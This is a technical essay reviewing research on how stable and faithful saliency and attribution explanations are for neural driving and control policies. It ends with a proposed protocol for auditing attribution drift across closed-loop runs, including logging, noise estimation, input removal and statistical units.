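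"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units left fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the explanations had a larger effect. In one example, they moved the highlight from a lorry to the cloud above it, while the network still recognised the lorry. The figure for random changes exaggerates what a person would notice, though, because the paper's appendix reports that these changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the saliency maps.

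Explanations can also change before predictions do. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that small amounts of noise reduced accuracy only mildly but made explanations much less similar. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label does, so it misses smaller changes in the output that a steering command would reveal.

Someone supervising a car has much less time than a clinician. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) note that a takeover usually lasts a few seconds, during which the driver must receive the request, take the wheel and pedals, and act safely. At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 90 frames in three seconds. Ninety different maps would be of little use to the driver even if all were correct, but a highlight that stayed on a disappearing lane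 edge might help.

There is less evidence about how people react to inconsistency. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) asserts that people expect nearby inputs to have similar important factors. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* asserts that contradictory explanations would lead to mistrust, but neither claim comes from a user study.

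*Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) reports a study of incorrect explanations. Atakishiyev used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to explain five traffic scenes. Its answers to ordinary questions seemed correct, but its answers to adversarial questions about the same scenes were factually wrong. Participants judged the explanations and reported how safe and comfortable they would feel with incorrect ones. Each scene had conflicting explanations, but the design can't separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of error. Separating them would require showing people correct explanation maps, some that flicker and some that stay still.

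A steady display can also do harm. If the policy switches from relying on the lane marking to relying on the kerb just before a takeover, the driver needs to see the switch. Supervisors therefore have reason to want explanations that stay stable only while the policy does.

### The case against an unconditional demand

*ExSum* (2022) objects that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness." Its example is a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above a threshold. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features, so a correct explainer has to give these near-identical inputs different explanations.

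Neural networks can be irregular without having an explicit branch. Suppose that a steering policy has one input x, the angle suggested by the lane, and computes

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{0.0001}\right)$$

with both x and f(x) in degrees. The added term never moves the command by more than 0.01°. The gradient is

$$f'(x)=1+\frac{0.01}{0.0001}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{0.0001}\right)=1+100\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{0.0001}\right)$$

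The gradient swings between −99 and 101, completing a cycle every time x changes by about 0.0006°. It is 101 at x = 0 and −99 at x = 0.000314, although the two commands differ by only 0.0003°. The local Lipschitz ratio between these points is about 640,000, so the gradient would fail any robustness test even though it is exactly right. An explainer that returned 1 at both points would pass despite getting the derivative wrong.

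A more familiar jump occurs when a steering command reaches its limit. Suppose the policy outputs x when x is at most 25°, and 25° otherwise. The gradient is 1 at x = 24.9° and 0 at x = 25.1°. The zero is correct, because a slightly sharper bend would not turn the wheels any further. But on a display, the highlight would vanish in the tightest part of the bend, and a driver might conclude that the car had stopped responding to the road.

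SHAP does not have this jump. With a background average of 0°, it attributes 24.9° to the lane on one side of the limit and 25° on the other. For the linear compressor controller, by contrast, the gradient stayed constant while the SHAP value changed, so neither explainer is steadier in general.

Ghorbani and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a gradient map correctly captures the network's sensitivity both before and after an image changes, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. For a small change δ in the input, the change in the gradient is approximately

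$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. In a linear model, H is zero and the map never changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues also show why images are especially vulnerable. For a function g(w·x), which applies one nonlinearity to a weighted sum, they choose a worst-case change of size ε in every input. The gradient then changes by a proportion

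$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs. With ε = 0.01 and g''/g' = 1, six inputs give a change of about 2 per cent, but the 44,800 pixels of a small camera image give 212 per cent. By this estimate, an industrial controller with a handful of sensors should have much steadier gradients than a network that drives from a camera. In this one-layer model, every score changes by the same proportion, so a rescaled map would look the same. A change in the pattern requires a more complex network.

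### Exact but useless

The obvious reply to the oscillating example is that nobody driving the car needs to know about a gradient of −99. Sensor noise alone would move x through many cycles, and the person wants to know that the car steers with the lane. Averaging the gradient over random noise of standard deviation σ, as SmoothGrad does, gives

$$\mathbb E\,[f'(x+\varepsilon)]=1+100\,e^{-\sigma^2/(2\times 0.0001^2)}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{0.0001}\right)$$

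| Noise σ | Range of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | −99 to 101 |
| 0.0001° | −60 to 62 |
| 0.0003° | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 0.0005° | 0.9996 to 1.0004 |

The instability disappears once the noise covers most of a cycle. At the steering limit, 1° of noise makes the sudden drop gradual, from 0.84 at 24° to 0.5 at 25° and 0.16 at 26°.

But the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the policy, not of the policy itself, because averaging over Gaussian noise is equivalent to convolution with a smoothing kernel. *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers that is unrelated to the driving network DAVE-2, uses this equivalence. The averaged gradient therefore measures how the command responds on average to changes of about size σ, not how it responds to an infinitesimal change.

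Which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, including deletion tests. Near x = 2°, the raw gradient can be 101, which predicts that the output would change by 202° if a deletion test set the input to zero. The actual change is 2°, give or take 0.01°. The averaged gradient predicts 2°, so it would score as more faithful than the exact derivative on that test.

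Averaging becomes dangerous when the irregularity matters. If the formula used 5 instead of 0.01, tiny changes in the lane angle could change the command by up to 10°. With σ = 0.001°, the averaged gradient is almost exactly 1 for both policies, so the safe policy and the unsafe one get the same explanation. A display of averaged gradients would also need to show how much the command varies over the same noise, which would be at most 0.01° either side of the trend for the safe policy and 5° for the unsafe one.

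Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same difficulty. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and ask whether its explanation should include the noisy pixels. They think there is probably no absolute answer. Someone debugging the model needs an exact trace from output to input, including the noise. Someone trying to understand both the model and the phenomenon it represents needs the parts of the input that the model uses consistently. In that case, they suggest, the explanation may have to be more robust than the model. This would be risky with the second policy above, because a steady explanation would hide the car's unsteady behavior.

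### Measuring change relative to the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, try to avoid the choice. They object that the usual Lipschitz ratio assumes a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. In their example, a small network gives an input and its slightly altered copies the same label, but the internal representations of some copies are closer to those of the other class. They argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, and propose dividing the change in the explanation by a measure of the change in the model. Their ratio for inputs is

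$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\!\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The maximum runs over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Two other ratios, relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS), keep the numerator but change the denominator. RRS uses the proportional change in an internal layer, and ROS uses the difference in the network's output scores. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations.

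The lane-keeping policy with memory shows why the choice of denominator matters. The frame and the command are identical in the two cases, so RIS and ROS would be enormous, limited only by ε_min. If the internal state counts as a representation, it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a proportional change of 0.89. The attribution moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a proportional change of 8.05, so RRS is about 9. Only RRS accounts for the change in internal state that caused the attribution to change. This use of RRS extends the method, since Agarwal and colleagues tested only classifiers without memory.

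The example also shows a weakness in the numerator. Nearly all of the 8.05 comes from the kerb's score, which started small and grew by 800 per cent. Most pixels in a typical attribution map have scores near zero, so minor changes in unimportant pixels could dominate the ratio. At the steering limit, where the gradient is zero, the numerator is undefined.

Dividing by the change in output doesn't make the oscillating policy's explanations score as stable either. Between x = 0 and x = 0.000314, its gradient changes by 198 per cent and its command by only 0.0003°, so ROS is about 6,300. An exact gradient is rated very unstable because the command hardly moved. RRS can make a bad explanation look acceptable when an internal layer changes a lot, because it compares only the sizes of the two changes and doesn't check that the explanation changed in the right way.

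Agarwal and colleagues altered each of 100 inputs 50 times in tests on credit, bail and income data. SmoothGrad's explanations were the most stable relative to changes in the model's internal representations and outputs, ahead of the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) redefine similar inputs, counting two images as similar only if they are close together and the network's scores for the predicted class are also close. Small pixel changes do not guarantee close scores. For one image, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel led the network to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and changes of up to 0.06 raised this to 85 per cent. With an ordinary noise test, researchers may therefore mistake the network's fragility for a fault in the explainer.

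Their measure ranked explainers in the same order for well-trained and badly trained versions of a network, while an older sensitivity measure did not. However, similar outputs can have different causes, as with the policy that commands 2° because of the marking in one case and the kerb in the other. The method is also slow because it trains a separate image generator for every input. It takes 46 seconds for a 32-by-32-pixel image, so processing one minute of driving would take 23 hours.

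Research on explanations in words offers a simpler comparison. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test in which Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a model's input and checked whether its predictions and explanations became unstable at the same levels. For a steering network, a researcher could plot how much the command and the map vary at each noise level. If the map became unstable at much lower noise levels than the command, it would be a poor guide to steering at those levels, even if every gradient in it was exact.

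### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient were less robust but had higher fidelity. They ask whether this indicates a trade-off. Their definition of fidelity may explain part of the gap. It measures the correlation between the total score of a set of pixels and the change in output when baseline values replace those pixels. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient multiply gradients by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so they estimate something close to that change. SmoothGrad estimates a rate of change, so this measure puts it at a disadvantage.

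Smoothing the explanation and smoothing the network have different costs, according to Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They worked with image classifiers that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They trained other networks with softplus, which rounds off this corner:

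$$\text{softplus}(z;\beta)=\frac1\beta\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

A smaller β makes a rounder corner. The expected frequency of each map was then measured, which is high if the map has a lot of fine, grainy detail. The explanation gap is the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the network's raw gradient. The table gives both in the paper's units.

| Explainer | ReLU network, frequency / gap | Softplus network (β = 0.9), frequency / gap |
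|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 / 0 | 0.202 / 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 / 0.104 | 0.196 / 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 / 0.097 | 0.177 / 0.025 |

The softplus network's raw gradient was smoother than any of the ReLU network's processed maps. Its gap was zero by definition, since the gap measures departure from the raw gradient. A designer who can retrain the network can get smooth maps without post-processing, but retraining does not help explain a policy that is already in use.

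The gap is also a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares only the amount of fine detail, not where the highlights are. And a map can be smooth within each frame but jump between frames.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) deals with change between inputs. For a one-layer network H(w·x), the gradient is H′(w·x)w, which leads to the bound

$$\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

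The maximum curvature of softplus is β/4, or 0.225 for β = 0.9, while ReLU has no finite maximum because of its corner. At least for a single layer, rounding the corner limits how fast the map can change from one input to the next.

Smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness, up to a point. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a temperature setting to control how widely attribution spreads over the features. Below a temperature of about 3, a few noisy gradients dominated, and both fidelity and stability were poor. Fidelity peaked near 3, where most of the instability was gone. At higher temperatures, stability levelled off and fidelity fell as the scores became nearly uniform. This supports the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, but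 only while smoothing removes noise and not information about the model.

Training a network to have stable attributions can reduce its accuracy only slightly. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 for one vision transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, and each lost less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The scores remained low, so the networks were still far from consistent.

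*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking here is one that stays the same across separately trained models, not across successive frames. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the left and another on the right. A ranking that holds for both networks has to rank the markings equally, but a faithful ranking for either network must put one first. The theorem does not rule out faithful, steady explanations of a single, fixed policy during a drive.

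### Policies trained for smooth actions

Engineers may penalise a policy during training for changing its action abruptly, to reduce wear or make the ride more comfortable. This penalty does not guarantee steadier attributions, because it limits how much f(x) changes, whereas a steady gradient map requires a limit on how much the slope of f changes.

If x changes by 0.1° between frames, the oscillating policy's command changes by between 0.08° and 0.12°. A penalty on the change in command would barely distinguish this policy from f(x) = x, even though its gradient swings by 200 and the gradient of f(x) = x is constant. Limiting the size of the gradient directly would better restrict how much it can change. For example, if no gradient can exceed 2 in magnitude, none can change by more than 4. But a gradient could still flip from 2 to −2 between frames.

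Some controllers smooth the action after the network has computed it. If the car applies 80 per cent of the previous command plus 20 per cent of the network's new output, the gradient with respect to the current frame has the same pattern but is exactly a fifth of the size it would be without smoothing. Euclidean drift therefore falls by 80 per cent, but cosine drift stays the same because the highlights move around as much as before.

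Smoother steering also reduces drift by steadying the camera images. To separate this effect from a change in the network, a researcher could train two policies, one with the penalty and one without, and compute attributions for both on the same recorded frames. Any difference in drift would then come from the networks. The softplus results suggest that limiting curvature would reduce drift more than penalising actions would, but they come from image classifiers, and a driving policy might behave differently.

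### When each answer holds

It is fair to expect exact gradients to give consistent explanations only if the frame, the internal state and any random seed all match. Even a tiny difference between frames can justify a different map, and an engineer looking for faults should want to see that change. An alarm such as ThirdEye should also receive the unsmoothed map, because it may depend on the instability that smoothing removes.

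An explanation of how the policy responds over a range of inputs should give similar maps for similar frames, as long as the range is wide compared with the difference between the frames and the policy still relies on the same features. The range should come from the task, such as the camera's noise or how much the scene normally changes in a tenth of a second. If the experimenter widens the range until the maps look steady, the steadiness comes from that choice rather than from the policy. Most people supervising a car need an explanation over a range, and a warning if the command varies widely within it.

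Neither kind of explanation should stay the same when the policy switches from one input to another. Sengupta and colleagues make an exception for changes of operating regime, but it is hard to apply because the evidence that the regime changed cannot come from the attributions. It could come from a change in the internal state, or from a different response when the experimenter removes an input.

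## What an audit of attributions over a whole run requires

A full audit of a learned controller would track its attributions over time while it drives in closed loop, measure their stability and test their faithfulness. The table compares the six cases on these four features and lists what each case explains.

| Case | Attributions over time | Closed loop | Numerical stability score | Faithfulness test | Quantity explained |
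|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet heatmaps | Displayed live, tested on stills | No | No | Yes, by shifting pixels | Convolutional activity |
| Lane-keeping maps under noise | No | Some driving tests | For noise, not for time | No | Convolutional activity |
| ThirdEye | Yes | Yes, simulated | Yes | No | Steering command |
| Compressed-air controller | Yes | No, prescribed inputs | No | Only a comparison with an undertrained policy | Sum of compressor setpoints |
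| ERI-T | Yes | No | Yes | Usefulness only | Forecasts and labels |
| IMPACT-VLA | By phase | Yes, simulated | No | Yes, by deletion and insertion | Task success |

ThirdEye lacks only a faithfulness test, and IMPACT-VLA lacks only a stability score. But combining them isn't enough, because ThirdEye explains one steering command and IMPACT-VLA explains the outcome of a whole run.

### The nearest studies

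A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study with all four features. In the closest, *Depth Matters* (2025), Clement, Farsang and colleagues built 20 steering networks for a one-tenth-scale car with a colour and depth camera, and tested the most promising on an indoor track. Four networks completed five laps in a row. When the team added noise of variance 0.1 to the camera images, three of the four crashed. The fourth, an LSTM that receives depth as an extra image channel, kept driving at a variance of 0.3.

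The maps of this fourth network had an SSIM of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67 at noise variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These scores compare clean maps with noisy ones, not maps from one moment with maps from the next. The team used VisualBackProp, so the maps leave out the LSTM. The team also did not mask the highlighted regions to test whether the driving depended on them.

Other studies lack different parts of such an audit. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, includes faithfulness tests over both time and space, but the models it explains do not control anything. Razzaq and Zhao measured how far each of their networks strayed from the centre of the road on a controlled test lap, but they judged the attribution maps by eye.

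### Recording the run

The auditor needs a log detailed enough to recompute any step of the run. It should contain every observation exactly as the network received it, the internal state before each step, the command, any random seeds, and the times of events such as a lane marking ending or a gripper closing. If the policy produces action chunks, the log should also show which query produced each action.

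An audit requires more than a video of the drive. Clement and colleagues' camera ran at 30 frames per second, but the car's computer dropped about seven frames each second. The team later ran the network on every recorded frame and found that its steering changed from step to step about as much as it had during the drive. This suggests that the missing frames did not make the steering erratic. However, the replayed network saw frames that the live one missed, so its internal state and the correct attribution at a given moment may both have been different.

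To check the log, the auditor feeds a recorded observation and internal state back into the network. The result should match the recorded command, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the log is missing something, and the attributions would explain a computation that didn't happen during the drive. Storage is rarely an obstacle at the scale of Clement and colleagues' data. Their images were 212 by 120 pixels with four channels, so 1,200 frames take about 122 MB at one byte per value.

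### Explainer noise and camera motion

The auditor next measures how much the explainer varies by itself. For each frame in a sample, the auditor holds the frame and internal state fixed and computes the attribution perhaps 20 times with different random seeds. The average distance between the resulting maps is the noise level, and drift no larger than this is not evidence about the policy. The sample should include bends, bad weather and the moments around events, because gradients may be noisier there than on a clear, straight road.

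The auditor must then align successive attribution maps, so that a highlight that follows a parked car from frame to frame does not count as a change. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for road maps that a car draws as it drives, using the car's recorded position to move each earlier lane line into the current coordinates before comparing it with the current one.

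This works for a top-down map because every point has a position in metres. A pixel in a camera image has only a direction, so the auditor also needs either its distance, from a depth camera or simulator, or an estimate of its movement, from optical flow. Clement and colleagues' depth camera works best between 0.3 and 3 metres, which is enough for a model car but too short for motorway driving.

### Attribution change beside input and action change

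Drift is hard to interpret without knowing what else changed, so the auditor should plot it above curves showing the change in the aligned camera image, the internal state and the command. If the map jumps while the other three curves stay flat, the auditor should check the explainer first. If the map and the internal state change but the command doesn't, the policy may have switched between two inputs that carry the same information, such as a lane marking and a kerb. If the command changes sharply but the map doesn't, the map may omit whatever caused the change, although a linear controller also produces this pattern under a gradient explainer.

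An audit can measure action change with STAC, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). STAC uses statistical distances to measure how consistent a robot policy's successive action predictions are, and adds up the distances over the run. In the paper's tests, the total grew faster when the policy was failing. A running total can reveal jitter that is only slightly worse than usual but lasts for the whole run.

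The same approach would work for attributions. Suppose drift is normally 0.08 per step and an alarm sounds at 0.20. A run with a steady drift of 0.09 would never set off the alarm, but over 1,200 frames the excess would add up to about 12.

### Marking events in advance

Atrey and colleagues' tests of game-playing agents suggest that people can find a plausible reason for almost any jump in the attribution maps once they have seen it. Someone who has not seen the maps should therefore go through the simulator log or the video, mark the moments when a jump would be reasonable, and write down what should change. For example, the highlight should leave the left marking within half a second of when the marking ends.

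The marked windows have to be short, or too many jumps will fall inside them by chance. In a 60-second run, 20 one-second windows cover a third of the time, so a third of randomly timed jumps would appear to be explained, compared with 5 per cent for six half-second windows. If the policy outputs action chunks, however, each window must last at least until the next query, because the policy cannot respond before then.

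The auditor should also mark events that ought not to matter, such as a bump or a roadside poster. The pairs with almost no interaction served this purpose for Kim and Park. If the map jumps as often at posters as at missing lane markings, the agreement between jumps and marked events means little.

### Repeated visits to the same state

A car on a circuit passes the same place on every lap, so an auditor can find moments that are far apart in time but have almost the same position, heading and speed. Measuring the distance between the attribution maps from these moments shows whether a map that has gradually changed ever returns to its earlier state, which comparing neighbouring frames cannot show.

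Clement and colleagues' five laps would provide ten such pairs at every point on the track. At 0.9 metres per second, the speed limit they set for the human driver, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes an image every 3 cm. Each image from one lap therefore has a counterpart on every other lap within about 1.5 cm along the track, although the car may be further to one side.

The same laps could help test one of their explanations. A network using only colour images crashed at a turn, and based on its map from shortly before the crash, they suggest it crashed because its attention was not on the turn. If the network got through the same turn on an earlier lap with a similar map, that would count against their suggestion.

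If the maps from two visits differ by much more than the noise level, a replay can narrow down the cause. The auditor takes the frame from lap 2 and recomputes its attribution using the internal state saved at the same place on lap 1. If the map now resembles the one from lap 1, the difference came from memory. If it still looks like the lap 2 map, the small difference between the two frames was enough to change the map. The auditor should also try the reverse, with the lap 1 frame and the lap 2 state, because the frame and the state may interact.

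Controllers also revisit states in tasks other than driving laps. A compressor controller will receive the same pressure, forecast and loads on different days, and a robot arm can start the same task repeatedly from the same position.

### Removing inputs and changing the explainer

None of the steps so far shows that the highlights are in the right place. To check that, the auditor has to remove inputs and let the policy continue in closed loop, as Kim and Park did. Masking recorded frames, as Kim and Canny did, is not enough.

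The removal should test what the attributions imply about timing. Suppose the maps highlight the kerb only after the left marking ends. The auditor could hide the kerb for three seconds before that point in some runs and for three seconds after it in others. If the maps are right, the later removal should affect the car much more. A third set of runs should hide an equally large region elsewhere, since hiding any large part of the image may disturb a policy. Each comparison should use the same starting state and random seed to reduce the effect of chance.

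*READ* separates timing from location in a similar way. It ranks whole frames, then patches within each frame, then all patches across all frames, and removes between 1/16 and 14/16 of the video for each ranking. A single combined score would hide the difference if a map could find the important moments well but the important places badly. *READ* runs the tests both by replacing the removed content with the clip's average and by leaving it out of the model's input. It also includes the weight-randomisation check that the lane-keeping studies lacked.

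The auditor should then repeat the analysis with a second explainer, using the same frames for both. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP with gradients for the compressed-air controller. They averaged gradients over 800 random states and SHAP values over 120, so the disagreement in one version may have come partly from the different samples.

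Raw gradients and SHAP values measure different things, so it is more useful to compare when they change than to compare their values, allowing for changes that follow from their definitions. Agreement is stronger evidence if the methods have different weaknesses. VisualBackProp and PilotNet's original method both omit the later layers, so both maps could jump for reasons unrelated to the steering.

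### Flicker in perception

Many driving systems first build a description of the road and then plan from it. If the description changes for no good reason, the planner's attributions may jump even though the planner and the explainer are working correctly.

Shan and colleagues' benchmark, from October 2025, measures this kind of change in 42 models and variants that draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from sensor data. It compares two frames at most two steps apart and matches each drawn line to the same real one. It then scores whether the line was present in both frames, whether it stayed in place and whether it kept its shape:

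$$\text{stability}=\text{presence}\times(0.7\times\text{location}+0.3\times\text{shape})$$

The presence score is 1 if the model detects the line in both frames or in neither, and 0.5 if the line appears or disappears. One model, MapTR, averaged 0.912, so by this definition about 18 per cent of the lines appeared or disappeared between frames.

Accuracy didn't reliably predict stability. Using information from earlier frames raised this model's accuracy from 44.1 to 51.3 but lowered its stability from 71.6 to 66.6. In another model, StreamMapNet, the same kind of change raised both accuracy, from 51.7 to 63.3, and stability, from 83.8 to 91.9. An auditor therefore can't assume that an accurate perception system is stable, or that using information from earlier frames will make it more stable.

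Shan and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences of flicker with several scenes. In one, the boundary to the right of the vehicle ahead disappears and the car plans to overtake on that side. A frame later the boundary returns and the car abandons the plan. The benchmark uses recorded drives, includes no attributions, and does not measure how often flicker changes a plan.

The location score is also hard to interpret. The printed formula multiplies a line's average movement by 15, so the score rises as the line becomes less stable, but the text mentions an exponential function. The appendix instead describes a score that falls to zero when a line moves 15 metres. Under the appendix's description, MapTR's score of 65.4 would mean an average movement of about 5 metres between nearly consecutive frames, which seems too large.

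To find out whether perception caused a jump, the auditor logs the perceived road at every step. The auditor then replays the step, giving the planner the current frame's inputs but the previous frame's lane lines, adjusted for the car's movement. If the jump disappears, it came from perception. The steering command alone might not reveal the problem, because a planner that averages over several frames may barely react to a line that vanishes for one. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no boundary between perception and planning, so the auditor could only look for the change in its successive layers.

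The benchmark also shows that the time between compared frames can change how models rank. With frames at most two steps apart, PivotNet had a stability of 84.3 and MGMap had 78.0. With gaps of up to ten steps, PivotNet had 63.6 and MGMap had 68.1. An auditor should therefore measure attribution drift over several intervals, such as 1, 5 and 20 frames.

### The run as the statistical unit

A minute of driving yields over a thousand maps, but they are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, and every frame in a run shares the same weather, starting position and earlier mistakes. If n runs have m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same run, the frames are worth roughly

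$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten runs of 1,200 frames and a correlation of 0.1, the 12,000 frames are worth about 99. Doubling the frame rate would leave the figure at about 100, whereas doubling the number of runs would double it.

Kim and Park treated the task as the statistical unit. They averaged results within each of the 30 tasks, then calculated confidence intervals by resampling the tasks with replacement 10,000 times. The intervals therefore reflect differences between 30 tasks, not the tens of thousands of runs behind the averages. Advani and colleagues did the same with groups of related frames. For their lane-mapping network, adding internal activations to the simpler monitor changed its AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Treating all 4,439 test frames as independent would probably have made this interval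 too narrow.

Advani and colleagues also kept related frames together when they split the data for training and for choosing thresholds. An auditor who sets a drift threshold on a run's odd-numbered frames and tests it on the even-numbered ones is testing it on almost the same data.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about one policy on one track, the unit is the run, so five laps within a run count as one run, not five. For a claim about many tasks, it is the task. For a claim that a type of network has steadier attributions, it is the separately trained network, and Farsang and Grosu had three of these for each design.

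The number of runs also limits what a clean result can show. If ten independent runs contain no unexplained jumps, up to 26 per cent of all runs could still contain one, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 clean runs, the limit is 5 per cent.

### A 60-second example

In an illustrative example, a lane-keeping policy drives five 12-second laps in a simulator at 20 frames per second, which gives 1,200 frames. Explaining the run with 50 SmoothGrad samples per frame takes 60,000 gradient passes, or five minutes of computing at 5 milliseconds per pass. The auditor has flagged in advance the point on the track where the left lane marking ends.

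If the explainer's noise is independent from one map to the next and the distance between maps is Euclidean, noise and real change add as squares. The real change is then roughly

$$\sqrt{(\text{measured drift})^2-(\text{same-frame noise})^2}$$

| Comparison | Distance between maps | After removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same frame, explained repeatedly | 0.05 | 0 |
| Successive frames in ordinary driving | 0.08 | 0.06 |
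| Successive frames where the marking ends | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The same-frame distance of 0.05 comes entirely from the explainer, because nothing else changed.

Ordinary drift of 0.08 is above the noise level of 0.05, but noise still accounts for 39 per cent of the squared drift. The auditor can check this by using 200 samples per frame instead of 50, which should halve the noise to 0.025 and lower the drift to about 0.067. If the drift stays at 0.08, this simple account of the noise is wrong. If the account holds, the drift without noise is about 0.06, which could come from the camera's movement or from small changes in how the policy depends on the image. Aligning the maps would help to distinguish these two causes.

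The drift of 0.40 is eight times the noise level, so another random draw would almost certainly not have removed it. It also occurs where the auditor expected a change. The new map suggests that the policy has switched to the kerb, but the distance alone doesn't show this. The auditor would check whether the same jump occurs on all five laps, then run the simulator again with the marking extended. If the policy did switch, extending the marking should remove the jump, and hiding the kerb after the marking ends should make the car drive worse.

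If the same drift of 0.40 appeared on an unmarked straight, the auditor would rerun the explanations for the frames on either side with new seeds. If the jump persisted, the auditor would then swap the internal states, look for flicker in perception and try the second explainer. This jump would hardly change the average drift for the run, so the auditor has to look at the individual steps.

### What can run live

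A live monitor can log data and measure changes in the image, internal state and command during the drive. Attribution maps are harder to compute in real time. In the example, a SmoothGrad map takes 250 milliseconds, during which five frames arrive, while a plain gradient takes 5 milliseconds. The monitor could therefore compute a plain gradient for every frame or a SmoothGrad map for every fifth one. Grewal and colleagues doubt whether heatmaps are practical for live monitoring at all.

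Running the explainer on the same computer as the policy could also change how the car drives. Clement and colleagues' computer was already dropping frames without an explainer. If an explainer caused it to drop more, the policy would receive different inputs, and the audit would no longer reflect the car's normal driving. Using a separate computer or computing the maps afterwards from the log avoids this.

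An auditor can explain one frame repeatedly, try a second explainer and swap internal states using only the log. These checks can take as long as necessary, and the attributions still come from states that the policy reached by itself. To measure what happens to a run after an input disappears, the policy has to run again, in a simulator or on hardware that someone can safely reset, because the log contains only what followed the original commands.

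### Results that fail the audit

An audit can find fault with the log, the explainer or the policy, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Result | What fails |
|---|---|
| Replaying the log does not reproduce the commands | The log |
| Noise for the same frame is almost as large as ordinary drift | The explainer, at that number of samples |
| The maps hardly change when the network's weights are random | The explainer |
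| Hiding highlighted regions has no more effect than hiding others of equal size | The explainer, unless other inputs carry the same information |
| Removing inputs shows that the policy switched, but the maps stay the same | The explainer |
| The maps jump without a marked event, and removing inputs confirms a harmful switch | The policy or its perception |

If hiding a highlighted region has no effect, the auditor should also hide any input that could replace it before concluding that the explainer is wrong. The last result is a success for the explainer, since its maps revealed an erratic policy.

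Two explainers can disagree because they are defined differently, as when a SHAP value changes with demand while the gradient stays constant, and this is not a failure. If their definitions don't account for the disagreement and removing inputs cannot settle which one is right, the result is inconclusive. These measurements have no agreed limits, so the auditor has to choose limits before computing the maps, for example by requiring ordinary drift to be at least twice the same-frame noise. The explainer in the example, with drift of 0.08 and noise of 0.05 at 50 samples per frame, would fail that requirement, but it would pass at 200 samples.
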